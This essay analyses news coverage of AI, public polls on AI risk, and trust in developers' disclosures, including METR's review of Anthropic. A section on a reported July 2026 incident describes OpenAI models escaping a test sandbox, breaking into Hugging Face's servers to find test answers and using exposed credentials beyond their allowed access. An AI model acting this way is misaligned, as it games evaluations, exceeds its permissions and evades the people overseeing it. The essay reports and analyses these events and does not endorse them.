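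The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This somewhat overstates the change in mood, because articles also mentioned AI a third more often and so had more chances to receive such a label. Danger's share of all labels is a better measure, and it rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share for warnings tripled.

Two people also read 400 of the sentences with danger labels, half from each period, and agreed on more than 75% of them. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences. In many of the others, it was neutral or was helping to prevent harm. After the launch, AI was the source of the danger in 64% of sentences by one reader's count and 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% or 30.5% depending on the reader.

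Newspapers may have reported more warnings because people were making more of them, not because reporters themselves had become more alarmist. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included both the open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues also found more sentences about people making statements and about leaders, mostly executives and politicians.

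In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined AI stories in The New York Times from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noted that the newspaper called people from industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

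This 67% and the 33% from 2018 are not enough to show that industry's share has doubled. One study covered a single American newspaper and the other covered six British outlets, and Barakat does not give the number of articles or say whether a second coder agreed. Zai and colleagues' figures are closer to the 33%. Excluding journalists' own frames, business people offered about 36% of the frames and scientists about 31%.

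*OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarises a more recent study by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring. Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4%. Sam Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders and Dario Amodei 4%. The Mythos announcement came a few months later, so Anthropic's share has very probably grown.

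| Study | What the researchers sampled | Period | Finding on voices or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six British outlets | Eight months, published 2018 | 33% of sources from industry |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, eight papers in four countries | November 2020 to November 2022 | 13.4% of frames from business, 62.6% from journalists |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 free sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Articles with danger labels up from 37.7% to 44.8% |
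| Barakat | The New York Times | January to March 2024 | 67% of people quoted from commercial technology |
| Carma | 12,000 articles, 500 outlets in 37 markets | 2025 | Chief executives 43% of leading commentator groups |

### Hype or alarm?

Nielsen reports that people in the industry complain about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots", but he thinks the research shows nearly the opposite. Each side can cite a study. Carma rated 57% of coverage positive, and 69% of stories about investment. But *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a cautious tone in three leading American dailies, which gave more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis based on 300 articles from three American papers, lists "AI Boom vs. Bubble" as one of eight common frames, so doubt about the industry's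 promises had become a regular subject by then.

Whether news coverage of AI seems negative depends on what it is compared with. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that North American coverage of AI was more negative than coverage in China, India and the Middle East, but less negative than North American coverage of other subjects. The study used 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in these regions, and 4,000 comparison articles that turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Two language models judged the tone of each article. In North America, they rated 33.1% of the AI articles as negative, more than twice the rate in any other region, compared with 40.8% of the articles on other subjects.

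North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone, and they conclude that much of the caution reflects the general negativity of North American news. This step is less convincing than the comparison with other articles, because a warning about AI usually makes a story's tone negative. Adjusting for tone may therefore remove some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to detect. They acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causation.

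An article's tone is a poor guide to whether it accepts a developer's claims. A cheerful article can include several people who doubt them. Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for frightening coverage that accepts everything the developer said. A study that sorts articles into positive and negative would count such coverage as critical.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from 2020 to 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They rejected the charge that journalists had systematically hyped AI, but found that all three papers treated its impact as unavoidable and only its direction as open. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who wanted to resist. That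 is a fair criticism of whom the papers heard from, but reporters who told readers in 2023 that AI was coming whether they liked it or not were making a fairly good forecast.

In *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) found that news stories presented both big data and generative AI as revolutionary. If reporters describe every new technology this way, the description doesn't help readers much in judging whether AI is unprecedented.

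### The coverage of Claude Mythos

Most reporters had to write about Mythos without trying it, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Three articles show how their approaches differed.

| Article | People and documents quoted | Evidence | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, The New York Times | Anthropic's statement, unnamed technologists, Craig Mundie | Anthropic's account of the flaws, and private talks between technology companies and the government | What should governments do about it? |
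| Scientific American | Anthropic's statement, Peter Swire, Ciaran Martin | Anthropic's technical document and a British government test | How worried should people be? |
| Newport, his own website | Friedman, Anthropic, posts by security researchers | Earlier models' results, test scores, experiments with small models | Is the ability new, and should people believe the company? |

Friedman (2026) wrote *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* in the week of the announcement. He accepted Anthropic's description and moved quickly to its consequences, arguing that the United States and China must cooperate to keep such tools from criminals. Most of the policy advice came from Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft whom Friedman calls his technology tutor.

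Friedman told readers that the announcement was "not a publicity stunt", reasoning that technology companies had been discussing the security implications privately with the Trump administration. Those discussions are some evidence of sincerity, because a company takes a risk if it exaggerates to officials who may be able to check its claims. But the column cites no test by anyone outside Anthropic.

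Friedman's column also went further than Anthropic had. Anthropic said Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Friedman wrote that bad actors with the model "could hack pretty much every major software system in the world", and imagined children taking down the power grid after school. A flaw in an operating system isn't enough for that, because an attacker still has to turn it into a working attack and get past any other defences the power company has.

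Scientific American published its article more than a week after the announcement and could draw on a test of Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said many of his colleagues thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. He compared the test result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, because the test systems had almost no defences. The magazine asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply.

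Newport was writing partly about Friedman's column. People frightened by it had told Newport they thought AI's ability to find security flaws was new, and he usefully corrected them. But two of Newport's examples came from one experiment, and he relied on Marcus, who thought Friedman had "panicked" and who himself relied on Heidy Khlaaf.

Sceptical coverage, like credulous coverage, can therefore quote the same few people in article after article and make them seem more numerous than they are. This also happens outside coverage of Mythos. Ryazanov and colleagues mention an earlier study of American and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space.

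Other writers, including Olson, focused on why Anthropic had made the announcement. Anthropic's motive is a reasonable subject, but it isn't evidence of how many flaws Mythos found, because fear would be an equally good sales pitch whether the number was ten or ten thousand.

Scientific American's article was the most useful of these to someone deciding how much to worry, because it included an outside test and explained the test's main weakness. Friedman was at a disadvantage because he wrote before most outsiders had had time to test anything. The British result supports his premise that Mythos was a real advance, but Martin's goalkeeper comparison is a good reason to doubt Friedman's point about the power grid.

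### How distrust could change a story

Reporters who distrust a developer can look for someone to check its claim or write about why the company made it. Scientific American did some of both. Swire told the magazine that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that security executives and vendors also had an incentive to stress the worst case. Martin said organisations rarely suffer commercially "by predicting calamity".

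Vicsek and colleagues found that, in the American dailies they studied, stories about AI tools were more positive in tone when only the tools' own developers or vendors discussed them. Outside voices may have made the other stories more cautious. Or reporters may have called outsiders mainly for stories they already doubted, and taken the company's word about minor, harmless products. The finding fits both explanations, and it doesn't show that the less positive stories were more accurate.

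Outside checks also depend on who has access. In April reporters could find many security experts, but few who had used Mythos, and most of those worked for organisations that Anthropic had picked. A content analysis would count Martin and the AI Security Institute as two independent sources, though the article presents only the institute as having tested the model. The best outside check reporters could offer on the cryptographic weaknesses of December was confirmation from a British agency that would not name the algorithms.

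A reporter can write about a company's motives on the day of an announcement, without access to the model. That may make it the easier choice when the company won't let anyone test the model, which is also when readers most need to know whether the claim is true. The Mythos articles are examples of such stories, but a handful of examples can't show how common they are or whether they replace checks that reporters would otherwise have made.

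The content analyses above measured voices, tone and frames, but not reporters' distrust. Content analysis can't measure distrust by itself, because coders see only the published article and not the reasons behind it. Researchers could test the effect of distrust directly by giving reporters the same announcement under different, randomly assigned company names, then recording how many asked for an outside test and how many wrote about the company's motives. An easier improvement would be to code whether the reporter repeats each of a developer's claims as fact, attributes it to the company, reports a check or quotes someone who disputes it. Friedman's column and Newport's essay would then be coded very differently, although both are critical of something.

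### Where people hear about AI, and whom they believe

Studies of elite newspapers show what the public hears only if the public reads those newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues chose free websites because they thought most people get their news there, and noted that several of the largest earlier studies relied heavily on The New York Times. Lee and Park (2026) used The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal in *Framing Generative AI*, and both newspapers charge readers.

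Surveys offer more evidence about whom people believe than about where they get their information. The Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI could have done so through a newspaper, a podcast, a colleague or a chatbot. Heavy coverage also doesn't guarantee that people notice. Altman received far more press attention in 2025 than any other AI leader except Musk, yet many people in Tech Oversight's poll had no opinion of him.

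Reporters often quote people whom the public is inclined to doubt. The chief executives who featured heavily in Carma's sample were also its most consistently positive commentators, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Quoting more independent experts might help, since the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted them far more than they trusted AI companies. But most people would still get the experts' views from news organisations, which are also widely distrusted.

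Carma also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets and compared their views with the coverage. On trust in AI, respondents put safety and the prevention of misuse first (28%), followed by accuracy (24%) and transparency (22%). News stories about trust focused most on accuracy (32%) and transparency (27%). In most of the markets, news coverage expressed more excitement about AI than the public did, and in more than half of the markets it also overstated how anxious people were.

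## Does distrust make AI seem more or less dangerous?

Distrust of AI developers can make AI seem either less or more dangerous. Perceived risk, meaning how likely and how bad people think a harm is, depends partly on whether they believe developers' warnings about coming capabilities and partly on how well they expect developers to handle those capabilities. Someone who thinks developers exaggerate will discount the warnings. But if the same person also thinks developers are reckless, they will be more afraid of developers having a powerful model.

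### How the two effects combine

Suppose a developer warns that it will soon have a model with a dangerous new capability. Roughly, the danger a listener sees is:

perceived danger = P(capability arrives) × P(developer mishandles it, if it arrives)

A distrustful listener can think a capability is less likely to arrive and still see more danger, because they think it is more likely to be mishandled if it does. For example, a trusting listener might put the chance of arrival at 60% and the chance of mishandling at 20%, which makes the chance of both 12%. A distrustful listener might put them at 30% and 50%, which makes the chance of both 15%.

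These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the result. If the distrustful listener thought the capability only 10% likely to arrive, they would put the danger at 5%, less than half the trusting listener's estimate. Distrust can also add less to the perceived danger when the capability already looks hard to control. If even the trusting listener thought mishandling 60% likely, they would put the danger at 36%. A distrustful listener who believed the warning half as much would put it at only 30%, even if they thought mishandling was certain.

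The example also assumes that distrustful people expect developers to exaggerate. Someone who thinks developers hide their worst results might treat a warning as an understatement and become more confident than the trusting listener that the capability is coming. Both effects would then make AI seem more dangerous to that person.

Many Americans seem to distrust AI leaders but still think their warnings about AI are sincere. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from mid-September about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents said the leaders genuinely believed it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing. Later that month, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are about right, at least about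 24% of Americans distrust the leaders and also think they are sincere, since the two groups add up to about 124%. These people may still think the leaders are mistaken, since the Politico question was about sincerity.

### Research on trust and perceived risk

Psychologists studied the link between trust and perceived risk long before chatbots existed, often using nuclear power or genetically modified food. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic described a study in which 103 students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local citizens had been given the legal power to shut the plant down.

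Slovic gave several reasons why people lose trust more easily than they gain it. Accidents are specific, visible events, while good management often means that nothing happens. People also tend to find bad news more believable than good news, and once they distrust an organisation they avoid the contact that might change their minds. AI developers have the same problem, because the press rarely reports routine tests in which a model works as intended.

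Students rating imaginary news may not react the way people do to real events. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later found a similar pattern with genetically modified food in Britain, but people's existing attitudes explained part of it. Someone who already dislikes a technology will give more weight to news that confirms the dislike.

In Michael Siegrist's 2000 study of gene technology, people who trusted the organisations using it saw more benefit and less risk, and people who saw more benefit and less risk were more willing to accept it. In another study that year, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that trust was related to perceived risk mainly for hazards people knew little about. When people know a hazard well, they can judge it for themselves. This suggests that trust should matter most for unreleased models, which outsiders can't try.

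Lennart Sjöberg, another psychologist, thought researchers had exaggerated the importance of trust. He argued that people can trust experts completely and still think that science doesn't yet know enough. A person could believe that an AI developer is honest and careful but still worry because its own researchers can't fully explain how their models work.

Most of this research concerns technologies such as nuclear power and biotechnology, whose companies usually told the public that their products were safe. People who distrusted those companies had two reasons to see more risk, because they doubted the reassurance and expected bad management. AI developers, by contrast, often warn of the dangers themselves, so doubting them can make the technology seem safer. The older findings are good evidence that distrust makes people expect mishandling, but little evidence of how much it weakens a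 warning.

### Trust and AI in the same survey

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compares a form of trust with perceived risk from AI. It surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 and sorted them by how much authority they gave to science.

| Authority given to science | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI highly beneficial for society |
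|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% |

People who gave science little authority were only 4.5 percentage points more likely to see high risk in AI than people who gave it the most, and the moderate group was the least likely to see high risk. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five points. The gap in perceived benefit is much larger, at 18.6 points. Trust in science therefore seems to go with seeing more benefit in AI, but has little clear connection with seeing less risk.

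Part of the gap in perceived benefits comes from how Eom and colleagues measured authority. Their scale includes confidence that science and technology are good for society, so people who score highly on it have already said something close to "AI will be beneficial". It also measures trust in science and scientists, but someone can trust scientists and still distrust the companies that employ them, so a survey about developers could produce a different pattern.

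### Why a correlation doesn't show which came first

Even a strong correlation between distrust and perceived danger would not show which one caused the other. Distrust could make people expect harm, or people who already fear AI could come to distrust the companies that build it. Something else could also cause both, such as losing a job or a general suspicion of large organisations.

Poortinga and Pidgeon studied whether people's trust in regulators shapes their overall view of genetically modified food or follows from it. Their results fitted the second explanation better. If AI is similar, people might come to trust a developer more and still fear its models just as much.

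Young Americans' recent change of mind about AI is just as hard to interpret. Gallup (2026) found that they became more sceptical of businesses' use of AI, its effect on jobs and its overall impact. These shifts all appeared in the same annual survey, so young people may have lost trust in businesses first and then started to worry about work, or the other way round.

In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders, and 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These two figures don't establish a correlation, because anywhere from 47% to 73% of respondents could have given both answers. If the two views were unrelated, about 54% would have done so (0.74 × 0.73). A higher figure would mean that distrustful people were more likely than others to be concerned, and a lower one that they were less likely. Quinnipiac asked the same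 people both questions, so a table of how their answers overlap would show which is true.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped the closed test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) attributed this to an extreme focus on a narrow goal, and said that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

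Hugging Face was the first to report publicly that an AI agent had compromised its systems. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It described its findings as preliminary and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Sam Altman also posted about "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. OpenAI had described a separate escape by another unreleased model a day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

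On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used exposed login details to enter a few accounts on other services. The next day it said outside groups, including METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. It published its technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

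OpenAI's July announcement is only modest evidence that the company volunteers bad news, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. The August report is better evidence, since outsiders might never have learned about the missed alert. OpenAI was under some pressure because it had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general that week, but in July it had already promised a technical report.

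Slovic's work suggests that OpenAI may have gained little trust from these disclosures. Each one gave the public a reason to think the company was honest, but also a new reason to think it was careless. Someone who followed the story could reasonably have become more likely to believe OpenAI's next warning and less confident that the company would handle the danger well.

### Executives' warnings compared with a real incident

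Engagious, a firm that tests messages on the public, compared executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story in focus groups that summer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

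In July, the script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious reported "a sizable persuasive effect".

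The incident may have been more persuasive because it could affect both parts of the earlier calculation. An executive's warning is mostly a claim that a capability is coming. The Hugging Face story is evidence that some of the capability already exists and that a leading developer lost control of it. If the story raised the distrustful listener's estimates from 30% to 60% for the capability and from 50% to 60% for mishandling, the danger would rise from 15% to 36%. A warning that only doubled the estimate for the capability would raise the danger to 30%.

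People could believe the story without trusting an executive's forecast. They still relied partly on a developer, because much of what the public knew in August about the models' behaviour came from OpenAI. But OpenAI was admitting something embarrassing, and the victim had also reported the break-in, so listeners had more evidence than three company leaders' word about the future.

Distrust of developers doesn't easily explain why conservatives rejected the executives' warnings. In Gallup's survey, Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly more than other groups did. Conservatives in the focus groups may have thought companies would handle the dangers, or they may have disliked these three executives in particular. Liberals may also have found the warnings easier to accept because they were already more worried. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending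 humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned about this, compared with 44% of conservatives.

The Engagious tests are a useful source of ideas, but they can't show how much the incident changed anyone's mind. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive to the rest.

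The focus groups also had no control group. To isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to hear one of two scripts in the same week, identical except for the executives and the incident. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned headlines, but they did not compare executives with incidents. Because the July script grouped three executives together, the focus groups also can't show whether one of them would have been convincing alone.

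The wording of the story matters too. A script could describe the break-in as an escape by a deceitful machine or as cheating in an exam, and either description would be partly based on what OpenAI disclosed. Engagious wanted a persuasive case for safety rules, and its outline mentions the escape, the hacking and "deception". Listeners might have been less alarmed by a version that emphasized the reduced refusals.

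Participants in the July groups supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So people may want rules for developers even if they don't believe developers' warnings. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them properly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

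### How much danger people see

Most Americans are at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

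Fewer people say they expect extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
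| Politico, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Differences in wording explain most of the rise from 27% to 73% down the table. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned about it, describe the risk as moderate and still answer that extinction is unlikely. The word "concerned" is especially hard to interpret, because it can refer to how likely the outcome is or how terrible it would be.

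When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Distrust of developers may affect these two fears differently. An agent that escapes during a test is the developer's responsibility, but a criminal with a chatbot might seem dangerous even to someone who thinks the developer did its best.

People also see AI as more dangerous to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it would be that risky for themselves. This may help explain why only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues.

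The Argument also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI in their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely. Among all other voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. Believing extinction was likely seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters named AI as a priority.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Each could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put that ahead of extinction. Others may think politicians can't do anything about it. Some may not expect extinction, and may have chosen the gloomiest answer because they dislike AI or the companies behind it. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who said they were angry about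 AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If some people answer out of anger, distrust could increase the danger people report in polls without making anyone more afraid.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls gave little sign of how much doing so would hurt Republicans. His view fits what Engagious found with the Hugging Face story, although neither is strong evidence by itself.

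### Whether the warnings of September 2026 changed opinion

In September 2026, people in the AI industry issued several warnings within days of each other. Jacob Coxon gave one when he resigned from Anthropic, and another was Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Musk and Altman supported. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the Politico poll as a sign that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying".

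The poll doesn't show that the leaders persuaded anyone, because people who agreed with the warnings in September 2026 may have already held that view. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

Two Quinnipiac polls suggest that Americans' general view of AI changed little. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. Given the polls' margins of error, the true change in the share expecting more harm could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so a large increase is unlikely. But the question was about daily life, so people who had become far more afraid of the catastrophes in the warnings, such as extinction, could still have given the same answer.

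Two YouGov reports suggest the opposite. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. These reports are better evidence than Quinnipiac's question that fear of AI was growing, but they are not better evidence that the warnings caused it.

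Some of the increase had started earlier. YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty may explain some of this difference. According to Rutgers University, Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, but attitudes have since shifted along party lines. President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has played down fears about AI, and some people may have adopted his view or reacted against it.

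Comparisons between different pollsters are less useful. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was seven points lower in AP-NORC's October poll than in the May poll by YouGov (2026). The warnings are unlikely to have reassured people, and the two pollsters recruit their panels differently, which could easily account for a difference of that size.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Even if that share had grown since the summer, it would be hard to say why, because news about the Hugging Face break-in was still coming out in September. On the day of the Politico poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses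 two months before the main attack. Anyone who became more worried that week could have been reacting to the executives, the agents or both.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which interviews the same people repeatedly, finished its summer interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It could interview them again, ask who had heard about the break-in and who had heard the executives' warnings, and find out whose fear of AI had grown most.

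## What would make a developer's disclosure believable?

People who distrust AI developers have little reason to change their minds when a developer publishes more statements. It may help if outsiders can examine the company's records, or if the company would face consequences for misleading people. In 2026 developers and legislators tried both. Their efforts differ in what a company has to reveal, who checks it, and what happens if the company misleads people.

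### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is probably the deepest outside look at a developer's unreleased work so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's list of what else it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measures from particular stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

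METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for data. METR could therefore judge what Anthropic's records implied, but it had limited means of checking whether they were accurate. Running even a few of the models and comparing the scores with Anthropic's would have been a useful check.

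METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. It answered the first question partly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's plainer version in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which is that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

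When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look bigger, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence it could not publish, and it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

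On the second question, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal company Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

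METR doesn't seem to have been looking for the main finding, which is one reason to believe it. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. However, the finding was less awkward for Anthropic than it might seem, because the company was preparing to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

### The August risk report

METR's other finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the August risk report, METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but had left out its view that a higher figure was plausible.

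Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a report for investors, relayed the claim on 14 August as the company's belief that its work was not yet moving twice as fast. Because the uncertainty was missing, readers could not tell from this that the central estimate was just under two.

A careful outsider could have had suspicions. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed, and a researcher's output is not the same as the pace at which models improve. The private report was much better evidence, but METR had it only because Anthropic had shared it.

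In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey, for example, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic still gave METR greater access three months later, which suggests that it was not simply looking for a friendly reviewer.

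METR can't fine anyone, though. If it catches a company misleading the public, it can say so, and the company loses some of its reputation.

### What Anthropic kept hidden

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

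The redactions about bottlenecks matter most for judging what comes next. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. If that is right, the acceleration could continue, but readers can't check the analysis. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so it may not all point in the same direction.

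Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so Anthropic was not suppressing a result. But Anthropic presumably already knew the split, and the public still has only the company's word on how much computing power it uses for safety.

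Anthropic says it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious objection to full disclosure, because a company that published its methods might speed up the race it says it fears. The reason is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

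The same difficulty arose when Anthropic explained the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. The company credited human research and said its most direct evidence came from interviewing the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company calling this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". The evidence that best explains an advance is often what a rival would need to copy it, so redacting what would help rivals tends to remove the most informative material first.

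#### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

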